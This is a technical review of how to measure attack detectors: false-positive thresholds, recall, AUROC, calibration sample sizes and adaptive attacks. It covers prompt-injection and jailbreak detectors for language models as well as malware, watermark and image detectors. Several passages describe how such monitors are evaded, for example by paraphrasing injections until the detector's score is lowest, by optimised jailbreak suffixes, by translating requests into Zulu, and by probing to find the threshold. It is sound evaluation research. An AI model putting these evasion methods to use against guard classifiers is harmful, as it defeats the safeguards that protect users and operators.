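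| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Scams and misinformation | 0.894 | 14.5% | 21.7% | 68.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Hijacking | 0.625 | 14.5% | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | Hijacking | 0.585 | 2.7% | 96.7% | 100% |

At its old threshold, ProtectAI-v2 flagged a larger share of the harmless documents than of the attacks. So many harmless documents had scores close to 1 that the new threshold had to be 1.0. At that threshold, the detector caught one of the 60 scam and misinformation injections and one of the 150 hijacking attempts. Reversing all its decisions wouldn't help much, since that would only raise its AUC from 0.424 to 0.576.

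The text around an injection seems to cause much of this overlap. In Md Anas Biswas's paper, ProtectAI-v2 gave harmless-sounding instructions an average probability of 0.007 when 600 characters of ordinary document text surrounded them, and 0.600 when the same amount of meaningless padding did.

These results come from changing the type of attack from standalone prompts to instructions inside documents, not from perturbing a given input within a budget. The drop in recall therefore can't be compared with the drops under PGD described earlier.

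A high AUC does not guarantee that a new threshold will restore recall. Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) had an AUC of 0.894 for scams and misinformation, but it missed 68.3% of them once the FPR was back at 1%. The AUC averages over the whole ROC curve, while the threshold for a 1% FPR depends only on the highest-scoring negatives.

For the same reason, *Confidently Wrong* is probably too optimistic in attributing a general-purpose language model's misses purely to the threshold. The model, prompted to judge whether a text contained an injection, had an AUC of 0.909 but missed 80.5% of the hijacking attempts at an FPR of 0.1%. If both classes had normally distributed scores with equal spread, this AUC would allow a recall of only about 33% at an FPR of 1%. Raising recall to 75% would push the FPR to about 11%.

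### False positives that survive a higher threshold

An operator facing too many false positives would normally raise the threshold. This removes negatives that score just above it, but removing those that score as high as the best positives also removes most of the positives. In the running example, a negative pushed to a score of 5 stays flagged until the threshold exceeds 5, when only 2.3% of positives are still flagged.

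Suppose an attacker pushes 50 of the 900 negatives to a score of 5 and leaves the others alone:

| Threshold τ | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 91 | 92 | 50% |
| 2.33 | 75 | 58 | 56% |
| 3.00 | 50 | 51 | 49% |
| 4.00 | 16 | 50 | 24% |
| Just above 5 | 2 | 0 | About 100% |

Raising the threshold from 2.33 to 4.00 removes 59 true positives but only eight false positives, so precision falls by more than half. No threshold below 5 gives precision much above 56%.

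Retraining can also produce high-scoring false positives. Hussain and colleagues tested their retrained ResNet50 detector on the older, cruder simulations of internet attacks, using 168 grids under attack and 167 normal ones. It caught all 6,720 attacked cells, but its F1 fell from 99.6% to 66.8%. That implies about 6,680 false positives, or 40 for each normal grid, so the detector was probably flagging the 40 cells it had seen attacked in training, whatever their traffic. Hussain and colleagues describe the problem as a shift in calibration, but raising the threshold to 0.99 improved F1 only to 86.3%, which means that up to about 2,100 unattacked cells still had a probability above 0.99.

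When the limit on false positives is strict, a few high-scoring negatives can reduce a detector's recall to almost nothing. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* tested this on detectors that separate real photographs (the positives) from generated images. The detector OmniAID classified 93.25% of 2,000 unperturbed images correctly at its default threshold. When at most 1% of the generated images were allowed to pass as real, its recall fell to nearly zero. With 1,000 generated images in the test, 11 that score above almost every real photograph are enough to cause this.

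High scores on harmless inputs occur in other detectors too, as with the security-related prompts in Shire and Kim's benchmark.

### Reversing decisions within a band of scores

The operator could remove the 50 negatives at a score of 5 by ignoring flags between 4.9 and 5.1, and would lose only about one true positive. The detector would then no longer be applying a single threshold. In *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns*, Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019) worked out when reversing flags like this helps and when it does harm.

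Echauz and colleagues began with a model of a detector whose scores are spread evenly between −10 and 10. The probability that an input is positive rises with its score and reaches 50% at the threshold of zero. The detector is right 93% of the time, and most of its mistakes have scores close to zero. Suppose a second detector flags inputs as adversarial when their scores are typical of mistakes. It would flag every input with a score between −2.6 and 2.6, and the operator could then reverse the original decision for those inputs. In ordinary use, this lowers accuracy from 93% to 79%, because most decisions in that band were correct. They call this effect "ROC inversion".

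They then considered a campaign, a period in which many adversarial inputs arrive, and assumed that half of all inputs in each class were now ones the detector got wrong. The middle of the ROC curve drops to the diagonal that random guessing would give, which they call a "pinch-down". Between −2.6 and 0, positives now outnumber negatives, and between 0 and 2.6 the reverse is true. Reversing decisions in this band therefore becomes useful. The formulas in their model give the following accuracies:

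| Rule | Ordinary use | During the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold of 0 | 93% | 50% |
| Best single threshold for the campaign | 86% | 67% |
| Reversal between −2.6 and 2.6 | 79% | 84% |

A new threshold recovers less than half of the accuracy lost in the campaign, and reversal recovers most of it.

Echauz and colleagues also tested this on a deliberately weak malware detector. They appended bytes to files until the detector gave the wrong answer with a probability above 0.97. This produced 512 harmless files that it flagged and 524 malicious ones that it passed. When they added these to the 4,000 original test files, the whole ROC curve fell to around the diagonal. Reversing decisions in the affected bands restored much of the curve.

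The operator needs labels from the current campaign to find these bands, and has to restore the original rule when the campaign ends. An attacker who learned which scores the operator was reversing could aim for different scores. In the running example, the attacker could get the 50 negatives flagged again by pushing them to 4.5 instead of 5.

In some cases the curve is lower but has no dent to repair, so moving the threshold is the only adjustment left. In the model of Echauz and colleagues, this happens when half of the inputs are mistakes and fewer than about 7% or more than about 93% are positive.

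### When the attacker runs again

Retuning can look far more effective than it is if the evaluator tests the new threshold on inputs that the attacker built for the old one. In the running example, suppose the attacker can lower a score by up to 1 but stops just below the old threshold of 2.33. Lowering the threshold to 2.30 then raises recall from 37% to 76%, with almost no change in the FPR.

But the attacker has used only part of the budget on most of these inputs. Once the attacker runs the same attack against a threshold of 2.30, every positive with an original score below 3.30 can evade detection, and recall falls back to 38%. For several new thresholds:

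| New threshold | FPR | Recall on the old attacked inputs | Recall after a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 1.1% | 76% | 38% |
| 2.20 | 1.4% | 79% | 42% |
| 2.00 | 2.3% | 84% | 50% |
| 1.33 | 9.2% | 95% | 75% |

The last column is the same as if the attacker had used the full budget from the start. To keep 75% recall against a repeated attack, the operator must set the threshold to 1.33 and accept 83 false positives.

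An attacker may not know the new threshold but can often find it by submitting inputs and watching which ones pass. The attacker can also ignore the threshold and look for the lowest score. *Confidently Wrong* had a language model write four paraphrases of each of 91 injections and kept the one that scored lowest. This raised the share that Prompt-Guard-2 missed from 59% to 99%. The paraphrasing also weakened the attacks, and only about 15% of the rewritten injections evaded the detector and still worked on the target model.

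### Calibrating on attacked inputs

To avoid resetting the threshold each time the attack changes, an operator can attack the detector before deployment and set the threshold using the resulting scores. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* does this for a system that certifies photographs as authentic. The system tries to reconstruct each image with known image generators and gives higher scores to images it reconstructs poorly. A false positive is a generated image that receives a certificate, so the attacker tries to raise the image's score.

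For each generator, the researchers set two thresholds:

1. They generate a set of images and score them. The "safety threshold" is the 99th percentile of these scores, so about 1% of unaltered generated images would pass.
2. They perturb the same images with a gradient attack that raises each score as far as it can within a budget of 8/255. The "security threshold" is the 99th percentile of the new scores.

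For the generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, resetting the threshold using scores under attack raised it from 0.0365 to 0.038. The attack used to reset the threshold must maximise the scores. If it stopped once they were just above 0.0365, the new threshold would fail against an attacker who used the rest of the perturbation budget.

The stricter threshold also rejects some authentic photographs, even when no one is attacking. The paper does not report recall at the security threshold, but a test on 3,000 images from Reddit gives a rough idea of the loss. Of these images, 61 scored above the safety threshold of 0.0365 and 55 above the security threshold of 0.038, so the higher threshold removed about a tenth of the certificates. These counts cannot be converted into recall because nobody knows how many of the 3,000 images were authentic. They do suggest that most of the lost recall comes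 from the safety threshold, which already left about 98% of the images without a certificate.

The cost is much higher when an attack can move scores further. If an attacker in the running example can raise every negative's score by 1, the 99th percentile of the attacked scores is 3.33:

| Threshold | Recall | Precision without an attack | Precision under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 75% | 89% | 47% |
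| 3.33 | 37% | 99% | 80% |

At the higher threshold, the detector misses 38 more positives, whether or not it is under attack. In return, it avoids about 74 false positives during an attack but only about nine at other times.

A threshold set this way accounts only for the attacks used to set it. If the operator's attack is weak, the threshold will be too low. The researchers approximated the gradients through the reconstruction process because they could not compute them exactly, so a better optimiser might find higher scores. They also simulated an attacker who generated 100 images from one prompt, kept the highest-scoring one and perturbed it. Its score rose only from 0.0148 to 0.0154, well short of either threshold, but they tested only one prompt. They accept that an attacker with unlimited computing power could eventually get past any fixed threshold.

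The operator can account for a new attack by running it on the calibration images and recomputing the percentile, without retraining. This is practical for a known list of changes, such as cropping or compression, but combinations of them quickly become too numerous to test. Edits such as splicing two images together cannot all be listed in advance.

### What retraining can change

Retraining can change the order of the scores, which changing the threshold can't do. Standard adversarial training looks for perturbations that cause wrong decisions. Hou and colleagues used a diagram to illustrate that these perturbations don't always damage the ranking, so they developed a method that trains on perturbations chosen to lower the AUC.

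This is difficult because the AUC compares every positive with every negative. The running example has 90,000 such pairs, and perturbing one input affects every pair that includes it. Hou and colleagues rewrote the problem with three additional quantities, which correspond to the average score of the positives, the average score of the negatives and the difference between them. With these held fixed, the training program can perturb each input separately.

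In a more recent example, Hussain and colleagues improved the ranking by retraining. Their smaller network, SimpleCNN, had an AUC of 0.75 on simulated attacks that combined extra text messages and internet traffic with fewer calls. Three rounds of retraining on new synthetic attacks raised it to 0.96. For floods of text messages, the AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.85. The second improvement is less convincing, because a detector that had learned only which 40 cells to flag would reach about 0.84 on this test. To reach 0.96, the detector must also distinguish attacks from normal traffic in those cells.

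The same retraining made SimpleCNN worse at detecting attacks that suppress outgoing calls. Its average score for the attacked cells fell from 0.35 to 0.01, and F1 at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 52.6% to 9.7%.

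## Setting the threshold and choosing metrics for a test

An operator who retrains a detector or changes its threshold has to test it again. A common procedure keeps the data for setting the threshold separate from the data for measuring the result:

1. Collect negatives like those the detector will meet in use, and divide them into a calibration set and a test set.
2. Score the calibration set and place τ at the quantile that meets the target FPR.
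3. Freeze τ.
4. Find the share of test negatives that score above τ. This is the realised FPR, which usually differs from the target.
5. Measure recall at the same τ on unaltered positives, and again on the same positives after the attack.

If the attacker can also perturb negatives, the evaluator measures the FPR on perturbed negatives too, still at the same τ.

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, explains that a threshold set on negatives alone suits security work because harmless inputs are plentiful and change slowly, while attacks are few, change quickly and are hard to list in advance. A threshold set for a target precision would also depend on how many attacks arrive, which the attacker decides.

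*FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) applies the procedure to a detector that checks whether a company still serves images from the generator it had certified. A positive is an image from any other generator. For each certified generator, the paper trains the detector on 100,000 images, sets the threshold on another 10,000 and measures the FPR on a further 10,000. *NOS-Gate* (2026), which tests an intrusion detector for home internet gateways, sets thresholds during an initial period of traffic, freezes them and reports the realised FPR beside targets of 1% and 0.1%.

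### Sampling error in the threshold

A small calibration set gives an imprecise threshold even if its negatives come from the right source. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (Samaraweera and Shekhar, 2026) measured this imprecision for a detector of watermarked text, where a positive is a watermarked response. The watermark uses a secret key to label about half of the vocabulary "green" at each step, and makes the language model favour green tokens. The detector's score rises with the number of green tokens above what would be expected by chance.

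Samaraweera and Shekhar randomly split 1,000 unwatermarked responses 20 times. Each time, they used 200 responses to set a threshold for an FPR of 5% and measured the actual FPR on the other 800. The actual FPR averaged 4.84% but ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.82 percentage points.

Sampling error predicts roughly this spread. Each negative either exceeds a given threshold or does not, so the number that exceed it follows a binomial distribution. If the true FPR is p, the share measured on n negatives has a standard deviation of

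√(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 5%, the standard error is 1.54 points for the 200 calibration responses and 0.77 points for the 800 test responses. Together they give a standard deviation of √(1.54² + 0.77²) = 1.72 points, close to the measured 1.82. Twenty draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.72 points would span 6.4 points on average, and the measured rates spanned 6.2.

Recall varied with the threshold, averaging 77.8% on unaltered watermarked responses and 73.6% after an automatic paraphraser reworded them, with standard deviations of 5.2 and 6.4 points across the splits. Paraphrasing lowered average recall by about four points, less than the typical variation between splits. An evaluator who measured the two recalls at thresholds from different splits could easily have found a loss of 12 points or a gain of four. Using one frozen threshold for both measurements avoids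 this error.

A theoretical threshold would have done worse than a calibrated one. If unwatermarked text contained green tokens only by chance, the detector's scores would roughly follow a standard normal distribution, and 2.2% of them would exceed 2.01. In one split, 12.5% of the test responses scored above 2.01. This may be because the method first fills the green list with tokens that suit the context, and ordinary text also tends to contain those tokens.

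### How many negatives a strict target needs

The exact distribution of the error is known. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a paper on text that language models have memorised, states it as a proposition. If τ is the K-th highest of N calibration scores, the true FPR follows a Beta distribution with parameters K and N − K + 1. This assumes that the scores are independent and come from the same continuous distribution as future negatives. The resulting ranges are:

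| Calibration negatives | Target FPR | Score used as τ | Range of the true FPR in 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 10th highest | 2.4% to 8.4% |
| 200 | 1% | 2nd highest | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100th highest | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10th highest | 0.05% to 0.17% |

With 200 negatives, no calibration score is high enough to use as the threshold for a target false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%. Even the highest gives an expected FPR of 1 in 201, or about 0.5%.

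In the running example, an operator who used 200 negatives to set a threshold for a 1% FPR could get a value anywhere from about 1.92 to 3.03 instead of 2.33. Recall on unaltered positives would then be between 49% and 86%, and recall after an evasion shift of 1 would be between 15% and 53%. Two evaluators could therefore test the same detector against the same attack and report very different results.

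Berlin derives a simple rule for planning the size of the calibration set. At a low target p, the 95% margin of error on the FPR is about 2√(p/n). Setting this equal to a chosen fraction r of the target gives

n ≈ 4/(r²p)

The middle columns below apply this rule. The last column gives a different minimum, the fewest negatives an operator needs to claim with 95% confidence that the true FPR is no higher than the target. This minimum comes from *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026).

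| Target FPR | Within ±50% | Within ±25% | Within ±10% | For an upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 320 | 1,280 | 8,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 | 2,995 |

The error in an FPR estimate depends on how many negatives score above the threshold. Whatever the target FPR, 16 such negatives give an error of ±50%, and 400 give ±10%. Berlin tested a threshold set for an FPR of 0.01% on 139,315 legitimate card transactions, and 13 exceeded it. The realised FPR was 0.0093%, very close to the target, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0050% to 0.0160%.

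Deng's minimum comes from using the highest calibration score as τ. The true FPR then exceeds the target α only if all m calibration negatives score below the (1 − α) quantile, which has probability (1 − α)^m. Keeping this probability at or below 5% requires m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α). The small sample lowers recall. With 299 negatives, the true FPR averages 0.33% instead of the target 1%, and in the running example a threshold with that FPR detects 61% of positives instead of 75%.

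The claim can also be wrong for a particular calibration set, since a 95% guarantee allows it to fail for one set in 20. Deng used 150 images of faultless products to set thresholds for several detectors of manufacturing defects, aiming for an FPR of at most 10%. One detector had an FPR of 12.3% on 786 other faultless images, an excess too large to attribute to the size of the test set.

All these calculations assume that the negatives are independent. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), on intrusion detection, warns that many records from the same host or session can carry far less information than the same number of independent records. *NOS-Gate* measures its FPR on about 3.7 million short time windows for each simulated network and estimates the sampling error at about 0.001 percentage points. But those windows come from only 64 traffic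 flows, so the true error is probably larger. Assigning whole hosts or sessions to either the calibration set or the test set keeps related records from appearing in both.

### Negatives that differ from real traffic

More negatives do not help if they are unlike those in deployment. *Improving the Reliability of Anomaly Detection for Encrypted OPC UA Traffic* (2026) tested four intrusion detectors on factory equipment that communicates over a private 5G network. At frozen thresholds, their FPRs rose from 4.6–5.0% on stable traffic to 5.1–7.6% when the devices' connections varied in legitimate ways.

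*Beyond AUROC* found much larger errors for jailbreak detectors. It tested four detectors that examine the internal activity of the language model receiving the prompt. It ran each one on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna against twelve published jailbreak families, with 19 to 500 prompts per family.

They first set thresholds for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the FPR on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which consists of messages that real users sent to a chatbot. Finally, they reset the thresholds on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts. The results for one of the detectors, MTK, were:

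| Language model | FPR, curated threshold | FPR, real-user threshold | Mean recall, real-user threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% |

MTK caught an average of 96.5% of the jailbreaks on Llama-2 with the curated threshold. Much of that recall came from setting the threshold so low that MTK also flagged nearly a quarter of harmless real prompts.

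Sampling error does not explain the gap. *Beyond AUROC* reports that, with only 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly have raised the realised FPR to about 9%, but no further. MTK also had a lower FPR when calibrated on equally small samples of real prompts. One cause is that MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with 1,600 reference prompts, some of which also come from Dolly. Dolly prompts therefore get unusually low scores, and a threshold set on them is too low for other traffic.

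Some realistic negatives make the target FPR unreachable. Shire and Kim tried to choose a threshold for DeBERTa-v3 directly on their 1,472 harmless security-related prompts, which favours the detector. Among the thresholds that caught at least half of the injections, the lowest FPR was 15.5%.

### High AUROC and low recall

After recalibration on real prompts, MTK still missed most jailbreaks from some families for which its AUROC was high. The clearest case is SAA, a family that adds an optimised suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA but a recall of 11.4%. If the scores of both classes were normally distributed with equal variance, that AUROC would correspond to a recall of about 73% at the same FPR.

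MTK catches all of these prompts once the FPR rises from 5.4% to 7.6%. Since the AUROC averages recall over all FPRs, the misses below that point barely lower it. A detector that caught nothing below an FPR of 6% and everything above it would have an AUROC of 0.94. Likewise, a detector can miss every attack at FPRs below 1% and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

FPRs of 5.4% and 7.6% are 27 and 38 false positives among the 500 test prompts. Raising recall from 11% to 100% would therefore add only 11 false positives, and a different calibration sample could have put τ low enough to catch many more attacks. *Beyond AUROC* treats this result as sensitive to sampling for that reason, but considers the 0.2% recall for SAA on Llama-3 a stable failure.

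The published SAA prompts all contain essentially the same request, so the researchers combined the suffixes with 850 different requests. They also tested those requests without the suffix, again at the 5% threshold:

| Language model | AUROC, with suffix | Recall, with suffix | AUROC, without | Recall, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.940 | 11.2% | 0.979 | 93.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.851 | 0.7% | 0.986 | 96.9% |
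| Mistral | 0.978 | 99.9% | 0.978 | 99.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.745 | 1.8% | 0.781 | 6.7% |

On Llama-2, the suffix cut recall by 82 points but lowered the AUROC by only 0.039. On Vicuna, the detector missed nearly all the requests with or without the suffix, so someone who tested only suffixed prompts would have wrongly attributed the misses to the suffix.

A stricter limit on false alarms reduced recall further. At an FPR of 1%, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of the jailbreaks on average, although the highest average AUROC was 0.962. Detectors could also rank differently at this FPR than by AUROC. On Llama-2, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.935 and caught 12.5% of jailbreaks. A much simpler baseline, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, had an AUROC of 0.574 but caught 17.1%. It caught every SAA prompt because their suffixes look like gibberish,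 but it caught few fluent jailbreaks.

MTK's recall also depended heavily on its reference prompts. On Mistral, it caught anywhere from none to all of the same SAA prompts when the researchers redrew only the reference set. They also replaced 200 malicious references with prompts in the style of SAA and recalibrated. On Llama-3, this raised recall for SAA from 0.2% to 100%, but average recall for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, it lowered both figures. Changing the references changes the scoring model itself, so recall measured with only one reference set may be high by chance.

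*Beyond AUROC* assumes an attacker who submits published jailbreaks and does not adapt them to the detector. For example, nobody optimised the SAA suffixes against MTK. An attacker who did could probably lower recall further, so the study's figures are better evidence of a detector's weaknesses than of the protection it offers.

### What each metric hides

In the running example, an evasion shift of 1 affects the common metrics very differently:

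| Metric | No attack | Shift of 1 | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.92 | Recall and FPR at the threshold in use |
| Average precision, 10% prevalence | 0.91 | 0.67 | The same, and the effect of prevalence |
| F1 at τ = 2.33, 10% prevalence | 81% | 51% | The balance between misses and false alarms |
| Recall at an FPR of 1% | 75% | 37% | The share of flags that are wrong |
| Precision at τ = 2.33, 10% prevalence | 89% | 80% | Missed positives |

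Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall. *PsychoPass* (2026) notes that a detector that gives every input the same score has an average precision equal to the prevalence, whereas its AUROC is 0.5. An average precision of 0.67 is well above this baseline at a prevalence of 10% but much closer to it at 50%. On a test set that is half positives, the same shift in the running example lowers average precision only from 0.98 to 0.92, like the AUROC.

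Many researchers prefer average precision when positives are rare. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that average precision and AUROC rank two detectors in the same order unless their ROC curves cross. If the curves cross and the metrics disagree, average precision favours the detector that performs better at low FPRs. This is useful when the false alarm limit is strict, but the estimate of average precision is imprecise when the test has few positives. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rejects the general claim that average precision is better for rare positives. It shows that average precision can unduly reward improvements in groups where positives are more common, which could hide a weakness in groups that attackers rarely target.

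F1 treats precision and recall symmetrically. A detector with a precision of 37% and a recall of 80% would have the same F1 as the example detector after the shift, but it would raise 136 false alarms instead of nine. F1 also changes with prevalence, and so does the threshold that maximises it. *CODE-II* (2025), on the automatic reading of heart recordings, chose F1-maximising thresholds on validation data and kept them fixed for the test. It notes that the results then depend on any shift in prevalence or score calibration between the two sets.

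Recall at a fixed FPR responds more strongly to attacks on image detectors too. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested their company's detector of generated images on RAID, the benchmark by Eddoubi and colleagues, whose perturbations come from attacks on seven other detectors:

| Perturbation budget ε | AUROC | Recall at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.969 | 71.0% |
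| 8/255 | 0.894 | 43.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.821 | 26.1% |
| 32/255 | 0.695 | 11.4% |

Holding the FPR fixed can change the threshold. Miyachi and Uys appear to have read each recall from the ROC curve at the fixed FPR, which amounts to choosing a new threshold after every attack. This makes no difference if the attacker perturbs only positives, but RAID also contains perturbed real images. In the running example, if positive scores fall by 1 and negative scores rise by 1, the original threshold of 2.33 gives a recall of 37% at an FPR of 9%. Restoring the FPR to 1% requires a threshold of 3.33, where recall is 9%. Both results are valid, but only the first applies to a detector whose operator has not responded to the attack.

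Even at a suitable FPR, recall averaged over different attacks can hide an almost complete failure on one of them. MTK's mean recall on Llama-2 was 57%, but it ranged from 96.3% for jailbreaks collected from the internet to 3.4% for requests translated into Zulu, which an attacker who could choose between them would use.

Precision depends on prevalence, so an evaluator can report it with recall, the realised FPR and the assumed prevalence to let others recompute it for their own traffic. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* recommends publishing the number of inputs in each class and the data used to choose the threshold. Readers can then calculate the confidence intervals too.

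### The case for threshold-free metrics

Researchers can use a metric that needs no threshold to compare models without tying the result to one deployment. A school checking essays and a platform filtering spam may use the same model with very different false alarm limits. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) makes a related distinction between metrics computed after thresholding, which measure the model and the choice of threshold together, and metrics computed from raw scores, which measure how well the model separates the classes. If a researcher compares two models at a default threshold of 0.5, the worse one may look better because its scores happen to suit that threshold.

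The AUROC also helps show whether a new threshold could repair a loss of recall. HiddenDetect, one of the detectors in *Beyond AUROC*, had an AUROC of 0.09 for SAA on Llama-3, so it scored most of these attacks lower than harmless prompts, and no useful threshold could catch them. Miyachi and Uys's detector caught only 41% of the images altered by the editing tool LaMa at a threshold of 0.5, but its AUROC for them was 0.98. Lowering the threshold would probably catch many of the images it missed.

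Threshold-free metrics can also vary less between runs. Deng tested one detector of surface defects with three random choices of reference and calibration images. Its AUROC across all types of defect varied by about 0.006, while its recall on the 33 small defects ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. The stable AUROC makes it easier to compare this detector with others, but it doesn't show that a factory installing the detector might catch fewer than half of the small defects.

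An evaluator who does not know the operator's threshold can average results over a plausible range. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) argues that thresholds are often uncertain in practice, such as in medicine and criminal justice, and that researchers too often use metrics designed for a fixed threshold or a fixed number of flags. For a detector with a strict false alarm limit, the average could cover only FPRs up to 5%, a measure called partial AUROC. In the running example, average recall over that range falls from about 81% to 48% after a shift of 1.

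## Measuring attack strength and counting the results

Measured recall under attack also depends on how well the evaluator's attack searches the permitted changes. If the attack finds one that takes a positive's score below τ, that positive is vulnerable, but if it finds none, a better search might still succeed. Worst-case recall at a budget ε is the share of positives that no permitted change can push below τ, so recall under any particular attack is an upper bound on it. Likewise, the FPR under a false-positive attack is a lower bound on the worst-case FPR.

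Suppose the budget in the running example allows a shift of 1 in either direction, but the evaluator's attacks find shifts of only 0.5. Because the search was poor, the evaluator reports a recall of 57% instead of the worst-case 37%, an FPR of 3% instead of 9%, and a precision of 65% instead of 31%.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with the model's weights can compute gradients. An attacker who sees only scores can try many changes and keep the ones that lower the score, such as a change that takes a positive from 3.00 to 2.90. An attacker who sees only whether the detector flags the input can't tell that this change helped, because both scores are above the threshold of 2.33. This attacker often starts with an input that already passes and moves it towards the input they want to get through, checking at each step that it still passes.

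An evaluator can reuse an attack's results at different thresholds if the attack ignores the threshold. PGD does, so Li and colleagues could run it once on a malicious program and count the result at all three of their false positive rates. MalGuise stops as soon as the score drops below the threshold, so they had to run it separately for each rate when they generated training files.

Success rates are hard to compare between attackers with different knowledge because the changes they are permitted to make often differ too. For example, PGD had a 100% success rate against the undefended detector of Li and colleagues, while MalGuise had 13%. PGD used gradients, and it also changed the pixels of the program's image without checking that a working program could produce the result. MalGuise could not make such unchecked changes, so the gap reflects differences in both knowledge and permitted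 changes.

The 13% also depends on the limits set for the attack. MalGuise could run up to six rounds of 40 trials on each program and enlarge the file by at most 5%. A longer search might have found more evasions and could not have found fewer, but Li and colleagues think a much longer one would take too long to be practical for a real attacker.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

Some defences add a second model that looks for signs of tampering. An oblivious attack targets only the original detector and ignores the second model, while an adaptive attack tries to get past both. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested defences of this kind for Android apps. Their attack minimises

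loss on the malware detector + C × loss on the second model

The loss on the second model falls until its score is a chosen distance below its threshold, and then stays flat. If C is too small, the modified app passes the malware detector but the second model flags it. If C is too large, the app passes the second model but the malware detector flags it. The attack therefore searches for a C that gets the app past both.

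Against this attack, four defences that used a second model failed on more than 90% of malicious apps when the attacker changed fewer than ten features. With 20 changes, the attack always succeeded.

Results for PAD-SMA, the strongest defence tested, show how much an evaluation can depend on the attacks used. In an earlier evaluation, its accuracy stayed above 83.45% against 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on the number of changes, so the attack success rate (ASR) was below 16.55%. The new attack succeeded 36.34% of the time with fewer than ten changes, 89.79% with up to 50 and 94.56% with no limit.

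Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attribute part of this difference to rounding. The detectors use features that are either present or absent, coded as 1 or 0, but most gradient attacks produce fractions. If an attack raises a feature from 0 to 0.3 and the evaluator rounds to the nearest whole number, the change disappears. They replaced only the rounding step of an existing attack, known as CW, and compared its success with that of the next-best rounding method:

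| Defence | Next-best rounding | New rounding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.45% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM (adversarial training) | 26.10% | 68.36% |
| AT-MaxMA (adversarial training) | 37.18% | 65.37% |
| PAD-SMA | 8.25% | 36.82% |

A flaw in these attacks would have made the undefended network appear to resist half of them. All of these tests changed the list of features rather than the apps themselves, so a real attacker may not be able to make every change. The earlier attacks on PAD-SMA also had no limit on the number of changes, so the comparison between them is still informative.

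### A test for the attack

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a way to check an attack before relying on its results. They alter the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its edge.
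2. Run all of them through the model up to its last layer, leaving those layers unchanged.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the inner points from the edge points. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the altered model, starting from the image. Every edge point is now an adversarial example, so an attack that finds none is too weak.
5. Try about as many random points as the attack used queries. If random points often succeed too, the test was too easy to reveal much.

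Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. Zimmermann and colleagues found serious problems in the evaluations of the other two and broke both defences with stronger attacks. Because so many of the defences were already known to be weak, 11 out of 13 is not an estimate of how often evaluations fail in general.

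If an attack fails the test, its results are no longer evidence that the defence is strong, although the defence may still be strong. An attack that passes may still be too weak for the real model, which may be harder to search than the altered one. The test checks the attack's search but cannot estimate recall at τ, because it replaces the layer that produces the score.

Zimmermann and colleagues use two versions of the test for defences with a second model that rejects adversarial inputs. In the regular version, every planted example must get past the second model. But that model may reject almost nothing in this artificial task, so an attack that doesn't account for it could pass. The inverted version plants examples that the second model rejects and requires the attack to find one. An attack must pass both versions, because one that doesn't account for the second model would not be expected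 to succeed at both.

### Recall at every budget

Recall at one budget can give a misleading comparison between detectors. Suppose a second detector has the same negative scores as the running example and the same threshold of 2.33, but its positives average 2.6 instead of 3. The absolute values of its weights add up to 40 instead of 100, so each change to the input moves its score less:

| Budget ε per feature | Recall, running example | Recall, second detector |
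|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 61% |
| 0.005 | 57% | 53% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 45% |
| 0.02 | 9% | 30% |
| 0.03 | 1% | 18% |

An evaluator would prefer the first detector if they tested only at a budget of 0.005, but the second if they tested only at 0.01. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend plotting the whole robustness-perturbation curve. The curve gives the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly at each budget, which is the model's recall when all the inputs are positives.

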